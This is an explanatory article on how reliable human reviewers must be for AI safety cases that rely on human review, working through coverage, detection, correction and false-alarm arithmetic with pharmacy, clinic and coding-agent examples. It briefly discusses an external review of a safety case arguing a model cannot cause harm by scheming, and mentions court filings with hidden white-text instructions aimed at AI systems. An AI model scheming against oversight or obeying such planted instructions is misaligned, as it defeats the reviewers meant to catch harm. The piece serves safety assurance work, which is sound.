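# How reliable must human reviewers be for a safety argument based on human review to hold?

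## What does "a human checks it" claim in a safety argument?

Human review means that a person looks at an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. For example, a programmer reads model-written code before it is added to a product, or a nurse reads an AI-drafted reply before it goes to a patient. Developers and users of AI rely heavily on this practice. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, calls it the most commonly proposed safety mitigation for AI in high-stakes settings. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

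The argument is that the AI makes mistakes, some of which would do harm, and that a person will stop the harmful ones. Whether this makes a system safe enough depends on how often the AI produces something harmful, how much of that a person looks at, how much the person stops, and how much harm from the remainder is acceptable. A reviewer who stops nine in ten harmful outputs may be reliable enough for a tool that errs once a year but far too unreliable for one that errs every hour.

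### Safety cases

Engineers have a standard form for safety arguments, called the safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from UK Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after the disasters of the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goal, and the company that wants to run the system has to show how it meets that goal.

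A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a worked example for an AI that helps evaluate tenders. The claim is that pairing a human evaluator with an AI is no less reliable than pairing two humans. The evidence is an inconsistency rate of 2.8%, below a threshold of 5% set in advance. The argument is the step from "the evaluators rarely disagree" to "the decisions are sound", and it is the weakest part, because a disagreement rate misses errors that both evaluators make. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn about this kind of gap, since evidence has to support something useful and a measurement does not automatically do so.

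Habli and colleagues concede that safety cases lack robust evidence of their effectiveness as a form of regulation and can become mere paperwork, as the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found. A safety case is still useful here because it requires the developer to write down what each safeguard contributes.

### Review as a safeguard

In a safety case, human review is a barrier between an AI output and its effect. The case contains a review-based safety argument if that review provides a substantial part of the risk reduction. Habli and colleagues observe that in earlier, partial automation of tasks such as driving or diagnosis, engineers assumed human oversight as "a central risk mitigation measure" and often built the automation around it. Their "BIG" (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument template places oversight among the risk controls of the whole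 system, alongside redundancy and monitoring. They add that if the human role weakens, confidence in the entire safety case may weaken too.

Bloomfield and Rushby approach human review from the engineering of critical systems. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that because nobody knows exactly how an AI component works, engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and check its output from outside while the system runs. Their longer 2024 report allows that human reviewers "might be expected" to provide trustworthy checks, but gives two reasons for doubt. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, and their understanding of how the system works and fails may be wrong. Some reviewers also lack the knowledge that the check requires, as a lay person would when checking medical advice.

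The 2025 paper sets a standard for AI-based checkers, which should be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". A human checker in the same position should arguably meet the same standard. A person is certainly different from a language model, but someone has to measure whether the person is more reliable at spotting a given kind of error.

### Two outputs, from generation to release

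Suppose an online pharmacy lets customers look up their past orders. A programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software by itself, to make the page load faster. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval. A colleague reads and approves it, and an automatic pipeline puts it on the live servers within the hour. The faster version skips the check that customers are requesting their own orders, so anyone who changes a number in the web address can read a stranger's prescriptions.

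This change can get out in three ways:

- Nobody reviews it. The team's rules let changes of under twenty lines through automatically, and this one has twelve.
- The colleague reviews it and misses the problem. The code is tidy, the tests pass, and a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one.
- The colleague spots the problem, but the fix is bad. The agent restores the check on the website and leaves it out of the mobile app, and the colleague, who has now seen the repair they asked for, approves.

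A single accepted change can cause serious damage. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, cite two incidents from ordinary software operations. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.

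For example, a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, messages a clinic to ask what to take for a sore knee. A model drafts a reply that recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. A nurse is supposed to read and edit the draft before sending it.

The nurse may never see the draft, perhaps because the clinic sends answers to routine questions automatically and its sorting software has classified this question as routine. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI assurance in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and that appointing competent reviewers does not settle this. Its experiment covered output routing for one task and one model, and did not test how well reviewers perform. The nurse might also read the draft, find the dose right for most adults, and not open the patient's medication list. Or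 the nurse might catch the ibuprofen but replace it with naproxen, a related drug with the same problem.

A reviewer can find and correct an error, and the uncorrected version can still be used. Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in operational risk, describes a legal case of this kind in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. In Hopkins's account, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court anyway.

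### The quantities in words

Each escape point has its own rate. The table defines the other terms needed to work out the risk from these rates and applies each one to an invented month at the pharmacy, in which an escaped error does £2,000 of harm on average.

| Term | Meaning | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One unit of output submitted for review | One code change; agents submit 1,000 |
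| Base rate (p) | Share of items that are harmful before any review | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Coverage (c) | Share of harmful items that a person reviews | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Detection rate (d) | Probability that a reviewer identifies a harmful item, given that they review it | 12 of 15, or 80% |
| Correction rate (r) | Probability that someone blocks or properly fixes a harmful item, once a reviewer has identified it | 9 of 12, or 75% |
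| Catch rate (d × r) | Probability that a harmful item under review is both identified and stopped or fixed | 9 of 15, or 60% |
| False alarm rate (f) | Probability that a reviewer flags an item that is harmless | 30 of the 600 harmless changes that reviewers read, or 5% |
| Escaped error | A harmful item that goes out because nobody reviewed it, the reviewer missed it or the fix failed | 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 |
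| Residual risk | Expected harm from escaped errors over a stated period | £22,000 a month |
| Tolerance (T) | The largest residual risk that the safety case claims is acceptable | £10,000 a month |
| Required reduction factor (k) | Risk without review, divided by the tolerance | £40,000 ÷ £10,000 = 4 |

The pharmacy's reviewers identify four in five of the harmful changes they read, but more than half of all harmful changes still reach customers. Review therefore cuts the risk from £40,000 to £22,000, which is less than a twofold reduction, and the safety case requires a fourfold one.

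Some of these terms are easy to misread. Coverage counts only harmful items. A team that reads half of all its changes could have a coverage of 90% if it picks the risky ones well, or 10% if the dangerous changes tend to look trivial. Even with a false alarm rate of 5%, 30 of the reviewers' 42 flags are mistaken, because harmless changes are so much more common than harmful ones, and somebody has to spend time on every flag. Bloomfield and Rushby treat risk as severity multiplied by frequency, but an average loss of £2,000 per escape is a poor guide to residual risk if one escape in ten thousand resembles Knight Capital's.

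The table also doesn't show which errors the reviewers miss. A model may tend to drop permission checks, and its reviewers may tend not to notice that they are missing. This is a shared miss, which occurs when reviewers tend to overlook the same errors the model tends to make, or when several reviewers overlook the same error. Where shared misses are common, a detection rate measured on a different set of errors will overstate how reliably the reviewers catch the model's errors.

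### Three claims in one phrase

A developer who writes "a human checks it" in a safety case may mean one of three things: that a reviewer exists, that the reviewer has the skill, time and access to catch harmful items, or that the reviewer catches enough of them to bring the residual risk below the tolerance. Only the third claim supports a conclusion about residual risk, because a reviewer who is able to catch harmful items could still approve everything.

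A name on a rota or a log of approvals is enough to show that a reviewer exists. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how organisations treat the formal presence of a reviewer as evidence of control, while reviewers under pressure come to confirm whatever the AI produced. A log can at least expose the worst cases. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, even if the job is documented as review. If 2% of changes are harmful and the errors fall independently, the chance that 300 in a row are all harmless is about 0.2%, so a reviewer who has approved 300 without objection has almost certainly approved at least one harmful change.

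Ability takes more to establish. Gaube and colleagues break it into preconditions. The relevant information must be available to the reviewer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. The nurse with no medication list on the screen did not meet the first precondition. Neither did any reader of the court filings that Hopkins describes in another case, where a litigant had hidden instructions to AI systems in tiny white text on a white background. In a third case, lawyers found 39 discrepancies in AI-generated transcripts by obtaining an independent transcript and comparing the two, because reading the AI-generated transcripts more carefully would not have been enough.

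*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* goes further and doubts that reviewers of general-purpose AI can have this ability without giving up the benefit of the tool. A narrow system produces a score, and the human judges whether it makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose system does the analysis itself, so checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the organisation bought the tool to save. The paper calls the hope of having both "incoherent". That seems too strong as a general rule, since checking an output sometimes takes much less work than producing it. The nurse needs a minute with the medication list, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional software can check some AI-generated solutions. The objection has more force for a long report or a large code change.

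To show that reviewers catch enough errors, a developer needs to state a tolerance and compare measured rates with it. One way to measure the detection rate is a seeded-error test, in which someone places known errors among real items and counts how many the reviewers find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists the result of such a test as one indicator of working oversight.

Published safety cases have not always had this kind of support. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues, whose team included the same Robin Bloomfield, reviewed the case from outside. They found no case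 studies or empirical evidence for the premise and judged it closer to an intuitive analogy. They gave Knight Capital and CrowdStrike as counter-examples. Both were accidents, so they are only indirect evidence about a scheming model, though they are direct evidence about whether ordinary controls stop a harmful change. DeepMind also had not specified what the oversight consisted of in practice or quantified the risks that remained from the weaknesses it acknowledged. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document in a deployment decision or meant it as exploratory research, which affects how serious these gaps are.

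The outcome of an analysis that otherwise looks rigorous can also depend on an unmeasured success rate for human review. *READY or Not* (2026) tests rules for deploying AI agents in businesses. Each rule determines which cases the agent handles and which go to a person. The success rate of human review is a stated assumption. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80, with the same evidence about the agents, raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 rules then sent every case to a person. No rule that still let the agent act reached a reliability above 0.775.

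## How is the required detection rate calculated?

The calculation starts with the harmful items the AI produces and subtracts the ones that review stops. If the AI submits N items in a year and the base rate is p, N × p of them are harmful. Review stops a share c × d × r of those, which is coverage times the catch rate, and the rest escape. Some escaped errors hurt nobody: the patient on warfarin may read the advice to take ibuprofen and decide to put up with the sore knee. If h is the chance that an escaped error causes the harm in question, the expected number of harmful events in the year is

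residual risk = N × p × h × (1 − c × d × r)

Multiplying this by the average loss per event gives the loss in money. For the pharmacy, c × d × r is 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the formula gives 20 × 0.55 × £2,000 = £22,000 a month, as before.

The three probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that they are independent, because each rate is conditional on the previous step. The product is exact as long as d is measured on the kind of harmful items that actually reach the reviewers.

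Factory quality control used similar formulas long before AI. Sankle and Singh mention work from 1991 that tabulated the average quality of goods leaving a plant when inspectors pass some bad items and reject some good ones. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate an AI system's expected loss per decision by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. Human review affects the probability that a failure leads to harm. Their worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and a $50,000 loss per harmful failure. If reviewers catch 85% of the failures, 4.5 incidents a month remain.

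That 85% is an assumption, and it has to be the value of the whole product c × d × r. Staff in the example review only approvals above $10,000. If a tenth of the failures fell below that threshold, reviewers would have to stop 94% of the failures they did see to reach 85% overall.

### From a tolerance to a detection rate

A safety case requires the residual risk to be no larger than the tolerance T, here a number of events:

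N × p × h × (1 − c × d × r) ≤ T

Without any review, the risk would be N × p × h. Dividing that by T gives the required reduction factor, k = N × p × h / T. Dividing both sides of the inequality by N × p × h then leaves

1 − c × d × r ≤ 1/k

and solving for the detection rate gives

d ≥ (1 − 1/k) / (c × r)

If k is 1 or less, the AI already meets the tolerance and the safety case doesn't need the reviewers.

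Suppose a company's coding agents submit 100,000 changes a year, of which 1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Every escaped error does harm, so h = 1, and the safety case allows ten escapes a year. The required reduction factor is therefore k = 1,000 / 10 = 100. If people review every change and fix every error they find, they must detect at least 99% of the harmful changes. The table gives the required rate for other reduction factors, and for cases where coverage and correction are slightly below 100%.

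| Required reduction factor (k) | Escapes allowed per 1,000 harmful items | Required d if c × r = 100% | Required d if c × r = 99.5% | Required d if c × r = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 50% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% | 99.5% | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% | Impossible | Impossible |

Detection rates are awkward to compare because the tolerance applies to what reviewers miss. With 1,000 harmful items, raising detection from 90% to 99% cuts misses from 100 to 10, a tenfold reduction. Raising it from 50% to 59% cuts them from 500 to 410, a reduction of less than a fifth. Both improvements catch 90 more items, so they prevent the same amount of harm if all errors are equally bad, but only the first brings the company within its tolerance of ten. The miss rate, 1 − d, is the more informative number to put in a safety case because it is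 easy to see that 1% is a tenth of 10%.

### Harmful items that nobody can catch

If the same company reviews 95% of its harmful changes, the other 50 are released without review. That is already five times the tolerance, so no detection rate is high enough. Perfect reviewers can reduce the risk by at most a factor of 1/(1 − c), or 20 at 95% coverage. Imperfect correction lowers this maximum to 1/(1 − c × r).

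The pharmacy is in this position. Its coverage and correction rate are both 75%, so c × r is about 0.56, while a fourfold reduction requires c × d × r to be at least 0.75. Even if its reviewers spotted every harmful change they read, an average of 8.75 a month would still escape, costing £17,500 when the pharmacy can tolerate only £10,000. Training the reviewers to read more carefully would therefore help, but would not be enough by itself.

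A team can easily miss this problem if it only knows what share of all its items it reviews. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to select AI answers for checking, shows that the error rate among unreviewed items equals p × (1 − c) / (1 − b), where p is the overall error rate, c is the share of errors that fall among the reviewed items, and b is the share of all items reviewed. Suppose the company can read only 20% of its changes, but its selection includes 60% of the harmful ones. The error rate among the unread changes is then 1% × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5%. This is half the overall rate, but it still means that 400 of the 80,000 unread changes are harmful.

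Even with full coverage, the detection rate is limited if some errors are invisible in the material reviewers get. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a check on food-assistance payments in the United States. Caseworkers and applicants make the errors, an AI tool flags discrepancies in the case file, and an experienced reviewer checks each flag. The simulation assumes that the tool flags 80% of detectable errors and that the reviewer's check leads to a correction for 80% of those, so the process fixes 64% of detectable errors. It fixes none of the errors that come from a job the applicant never disclosed, and a better tool wouldn't either, because nothing in the file reveals the job. For the software company, if 3% of harmful changes left no trace in what the reviewer sees, d could not exceed 97% and the reduction factor could not exceed about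 33.

### What can make up for weak detection

The inequality can equally be solved for the base rate or for coverage:

p ≤ T / (N × h × (1 − c × d × r))

c ≥ (1 − 1/k) / (d × r)

Suppose the company's reviewers detect 80% of harmful changes, with full coverage and perfect correction. A fifth of the harmful changes get through, so the company meets its tolerance only if at most 50 are submitted a year, instead of 1,000. It could reach that number by lowering the base rate from 1% to 0.05%, or by keeping the 1% base rate and submitting only 5,000 changes a year. Coverage can't make up the difference because it is already at 100%. If the reviewers detected 99.5% of harmful changes, coverage could fall to about 99.5% and the company would still meet its tolerance.

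Coverage, detection and correction cannot exceed 100%, and a shortfall in one limits what improving the other two can achieve. Reductions in the base rate are not limited in this way. Halving it halves the residual risk however good the reviewers are, provided they don't become less careful as errors become rarer. If the pharmacy's review process stayed the same, the base rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.9%.

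Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that where the stakes are high, the tolerance applies to the total number of serious failures, so failures increase whenever use of the AI grows faster than its error rate falls. If a new model makes half as many errors per change but the company submits three times as many changes, harmful changes rise by half. In the example, k would go from 100 to 150, and the required detection rate from 99% to 99.3%. A safety case that states p and d but not N therefore can't support a claim about residual risk.

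A favourable cost-benefit analysis of human review is not evidence that a safety argument based on that review holds. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when review is worth its cost: review lowers the expected loss if it reduces the chance of an error by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. The pharmacy's reviewers read 615 changes in the month, of which 15 were harmful before review and 6 afterwards. Catching the other nine saves £18,000, or about £29 per change read. Review at £15 a change would therefore be worth its cost, but it would leave the residual risk at more than twice the tolerance.

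### Common mild errors and rare severe ones

The calculation so far counts every harmful item the same. But a leaked medical record is a more serious error than a misaligned button, and reviewers may be much better at finding one than the other. The remedy is to calculate the residual risk for each severity class, with its own p, h, c, d, r and average loss, and add the results.

Suppose that of the company's 1,000 harmful changes, 990 are mild and cost £100 each if reviewers miss them, and 10 are severe and cost £100,000 each. Reviewers see all 1,000 and fix every one they detect, but they detect 95% of the mild changes and only 60% of the severe ones.

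| Class | Harmful changes | Detection rate | Loss per escape | Expected escapes | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 990 | 95% | £100 | 49.5 | £4,950 |
| Severe | 10 | 60% | £100,000 | 4 | £400,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 94.7% on average | £1,099 on average | 53.5 | £404,950 |

Using only the averages, the calculation would be 53.5 escapes times £1,099, or about £59,000, which is roughly a seventh of the true figure. Review would also appear to cut the risk nearly nineteenfold, when it actually cuts it by a factor of 2.7. If the safety case required a tenfold reduction, the system would therefore seem to pass easily when it actually fails. Detecting every mild error would save less than £5,000, so to pass, the reviewers would have to detect about nine in ten of the severe errors.

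The error goes the other way if reviewers are better at spotting severe problems, which is plausible where severe problems are conspicuous. Some evidence weighs against relying on this in software, although it comes from AI agents rather than human reviewers. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested whether eleven models anticipated defects that were later found in code for the same task. The models anticipated few defects, and their rate was 5 percentage points lower for major defects than for minor ones. It was also lower for silent defects, where the code runs but returns a wrong answer, than for loud ones that raise an error (12.5% against 18.5%). For people, the kind of error matters a great deal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a programming experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), the share of hidden defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% on one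 task to 75% on another. An average over such tasks is a poor guide to the rate in a workplace with a different mix.

Adding up the classes also allows an improvement on mild errors to offset a worse result on severe ones. A company that finds this unacceptable can set a separate tolerance for the severe class, with its own k and required detection rate.

### Expected events and the chance of at least one

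For severe harms, a tolerance often takes the form of a probability, such as "at most a 1% chance of a serious data leak this year". The formula produces an expected number of events instead. If events are rare and happen independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the two are linked by

chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−m)

where m is the expected number. For small values they are nearly equal. An expected 0.01 events means a 1.0% chance of at least one, and an expected 0.1 means a 9.5% chance. They then move apart, because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expected event means a 63% chance of at least one, and at ten expected events the chance is above 99.99%.

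A tolerance of "0.01 expected events" is practically interchangeable with "a 1% chance of any", but "one expected event" is much laxer than it may sound, because it doesn't mean the event is unlikely. A probability P converts to an expected number m = −ln(1 − P). If each of the company's ten severe errors a year would cause a serious leak on escaping, and the company tolerates a 1% chance of any leak, then k is about 1,000. The reviewers would have to detect 99.9% of the severe errors, and coverage and correction would have to be essentially perfect.

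### False alarms

Reviewers could detect 100% of harmful items by flagging everything. A detection rate therefore needs a false alarm rate next to it. Most flags at the pharmacy were already mistaken with a base rate of 2%, and the problem gets worse as harmful items become rarer. With full coverage, the share of flags that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the company's agents improve until only 0.1% of changes are harmful, and reviewers detect 90% of those while flagging 5% of harmless changes. Out of 100,000 changes a year, 100 are harmful and reviewers flag 90 of them. They also flag 5% of the 99,900 harmless changes, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 flags, or under 2%, are on harmful changes. If it takes twenty minutes to resolve a flag, the company spends about 1,665 hours a year on flags for harmless changes.

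Better detection would hardly raise the share of flags that are real. Even with d at 100%, it would be just under 2%. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats a standard mammography example that uses the same arithmetic. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women flagged have cancer.

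Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that generates a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of a break-in. If a detector caught every trace and wrongly flagged one harmless record in a thousand, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that such a low share would quickly teach the security officer to ignore the alarms, though he didn't test this. If he was right, false alarms can also lower r in the main formula, because when a first reviewer flags a harmful change, the colleague who resolves the flags may approve it along with the harmless ones.

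Reducing false alarms means missing more errors. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes this trade-off for systems that flag people who match several suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches makes false positives fall very fast, but at some point the system starts to miss real targets.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses signal detection theory to describe the trade-off for human reviewers. In the theory's simplest version, each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, harmful items tend to arouse more, and the reviewer flags everything above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the reviewer catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation has let its staff's skills lapse because an automated checker did most of the checking,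 and the checker then breaks down. The staff detect 21.5% of errors at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% at a false alarm rate of 20%.

Those two points imply that reviewers of that skill would have to flag about 93% of harmless items to reach the 99% detection that the company needs. More suspicion is no substitute for being able to tell good items from bad ones, so a test of reviewers has to include sound items. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), for instance, compared experts' reactions to 26 planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos with their reactions to 80 ratings that were about right.

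### Corrections that do new harm

The formula assumes a correction either succeeds or fails. But a correction can also introduce a new problem, and false alarms give people many opportunities to do this to items that were fine.

Let w be the chance that a flag leads to a change that introduces a new harmful error. The number of harmful errors left after review is then the number that escape detection plus w times the number of flags. In the last example, suppose reviewers properly fix all 90 harmful changes they identify and the other ten escape. If 1% of the 5,085 flags lead to a harmful change, that adds about 51 new errors, for a total of about 61. Without review there were 100, so review reduces harmful errors by about 39%, rather than the 90% it would achieve if flags introduced no new errors.

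Review prevents 90 errors and creates 5,085 × w, where w is the chance that a flag leads to a harmful change. These are equal when w is 90 / 5,085, or 1.8%, which equals the share of flags that are real. If old and new errors are equally harmful and reviewers properly fix all the real ones, review does more harm than good once w exceeds that share. Most false flags probably end with someone dismissing them and changing nothing, which keeps w low. The risk would be higher for a team whose members make changes just to close a flag.

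An experiment on clinical AI gives some idea of how often new problems follow a correction. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed patient cases step by step and had AI systems decide on tests and treatments. They took 150 cases in which a system had made an error and reran each from the error with different feedback. When the feedback stated the problem, the right action and the reason, 73.6% of the errors were gone at the next step, compared with 24.8% when it only told the system to reconsider. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two steps after 30.2% of the full corrections, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider.

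New problems also arose after bare rejections, so the gap of about 10 points is a better estimate of the effect of correcting than the 30.2%. Few of the new problems came from a faulty correction. The systems seem to have kept following the correction after new test results had made it out of date. These figures reflect clinicians' judgements of potential harm, not injuries to patients.

The value of r therefore depends on what counts as fixed. If a fix only has to remove the original error, r is 73.6%, and even perfect coverage and detection would reduce the risk by a factor of at most 3.8. Chen and colleagues also report a stricter outcome, in which the error is gone, the new decision is defensible and no new unsafe problem appears within two steps. Only 39.6% of cases met it, which would limit the factor to about 1.7. People who make repairs themselves also sometimes fail. Along the main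 route that Dissanayake and colleagues traced, programmers recognised 30 defects and failed to resolve four.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula uses a single base rate, p, for the whole year. It is still accurate if p varies while detection stays constant, because the residual risk then depends only on the average of p. But it underestimates the risk if errors are most common where reviewers are weakest. Suppose half of the company's changes are simple, with a base rate of 0.5% and 99% detection, and half are complex, with a base rate of 1.5% and 90% detection. Using the average rates gives 55 escapes a year, but calculating each half separately gives 77.5. If reviewers did best on the error-prone half, the averages would overestimate the risk.

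The usual way of estimating p also makes the AI look safer than it is. Naito notes that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are only the detected ones. A team that divides the number of errors its reviewers found by the number of items has measured p × c × d, not p. If the reviewers detect a fifth of the errors, the estimate is a fifth of the true error rate, so poor review makes review seem less necessary. Estimating p from a single disaster is also unreliable. Srivastava and Sah work backwards from Knight Capital's loss, using an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million, and infer a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment. The same calculation would give the same answer for a firm that had deployed software safely a thousand times before its one catastrophe.

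Detection isn't fixed either. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff detect 99.3% of errors with the automated checker's help but only 21.5% when it first fails. If short outages made up 2% of the year and detection dropped to 21.5% in each, the average would be 97.7%, and about 70% of escapes would occur during the outages. Coverage can also affect detection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewers who miss a larger share of dangerous agent actions as their load grows, so sending them more to review raises c and lowers d. If coverage rose from 90% to 100% while detection fell from 95% to 85%, the number of escapes would barely change. Using a detection rate from a quiet week therefore makes the result too optimistic.

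Errors may not be independent. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found near-identical insecure code templates in unrelated projects, which it attributes to shared models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that AI systems are more likely than human employees to fail in the same way at once. If the average detection rate is right, correlated errors don't change the expected number of escapes, but they make escapes more likely to occur together.

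Suppose the company's 1,000 harmful changes consist of 100 different flaws, each repeated ten times, and reviewers either recognise a flaw every time or never. At 99% detection, the average is still ten escapes a year, but the chance of 20 or more in a year is 26%, compared with about 0.3% if errors were independent. The chance of a year with no escapes also rises to 37%, from almost zero with independent errors. Clustering therefore makes the formula underestimate the chance of a very bad year and overestimate the chance of at least one escape. If there are also shared misses, the expected number of escapes rises.

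The chance of harm, h, is often the least certain input. Setting it to 1, as the worked example did and as Srivastava and Sah do, overstates the risk and so errs on the side of requiring too much of reviewers. Using a lower value requires evidence about what happens after release, which is often missing. Chen and colleagues cite a hospital deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record. The safeguards therefore stopped 42% of the harmful recommendations, but we can't tell from these counts how many of the 67 led to treatment that hurt a patient. A value of h based only on reported injuries will be too low if some injuries go unreported. For a security flaw, h may also rise over time as attackers look for the flaw.

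Finally, the inputs are estimates. A team that needs 99% detection and measures exactly 99% in a test may easily have a true rate below that. The tender-evaluation safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* allowed for this by requiring 95% confidence that its inconsistency rate was under the 5% threshold. The equivalent here is to use the pessimistic end of each input's plausible range in the formula, which raises k and therefore the required detection rate.

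## How much risk do safety cases tolerate, and how much credit does a human check get?

The required detection rate depends on how much risk is tolerated, and the examples so far have used invented tolerances. Industries with a history of major accidents publish real ones. Their engineers also customarily limit the credit given to a human response to a warning. Without a special assessment, a company may assume, at best, that the response fails one time in ten.

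### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, grades a safeguard by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it has to act. For a reviewer, each harmful item is a demand, so the equivalent probability is 1 − c × d × r. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The last column below gives the detection rate reviewers would need if review were the only safeguard, coverage were complete and every correction worked.

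| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times | 90% to 99% |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times | 99% to 99.9% |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 99.99% to 99.999% |

These bands are for safeguards that are needed about once a year or less. For safeguards needed more often, IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. The hourly limits would apply to reviewers at the software company in the last section, which has 1,000 harmful changes a year. To let only one through in 11 years, they would have to detect about 99.991% of the harmful changes. A company that described 95% detection of frequent errors as "equivalent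 to SIL 1" would be wrongly using the bands for rarely needed safeguards.

### Limits on the risk of death

An integrity level describes a safeguard. How much risk may remain is a separate decision, and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes figures for it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, divides risk into three regions. A company must act on an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. A broadly acceptable risk needs little beyond established good practice. A risk between the two is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the company must demonstrate this for the specific case.

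HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. A risk becomes broadly acceptable at about 1 in a million per year. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

Suppose a patient gets five AI-drafted replies a year from the clinic, and one draft in 100,000 would kill the patient if a nurse sent it unchanged. Without any review, the patient's risk of death is 1 in 20,000 per year. That is under the upper limit for the public, so the safety case doesn't need the nurse to meet that limit. Reducing the risk to one in a million would take a fiftyfold reduction, so the nurse would have to catch 98% of the fatal drafts. If the risk falls between the two thresholds, the clinic would have to show that further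 precautions weren't reasonably practicable. It also couldn't use the whole allowance for this one hazard, because the limits apply to a person's total risk from the activity.

### Layer of protection analysis

A fuel depot usually has several safeguards, and engineers combine them with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). After petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in 2005 and exploded, HSE and the industry formed the Process Safety Leadership Group, whose report *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) explains the method for tank overflows. It works roughly as follows:

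1. The team chooses one accident and decides how severe it would be.
2. It lists every initiating event that could lead to the accident and estimates how often each occurs. In the report's example, someone does a task once a week and makes a particular error 1% of the time, so the initiating frequency is 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 per year.
3. For each initiating event, it lists the layers that could stop the accident. A layer counts only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, and is open to audit.
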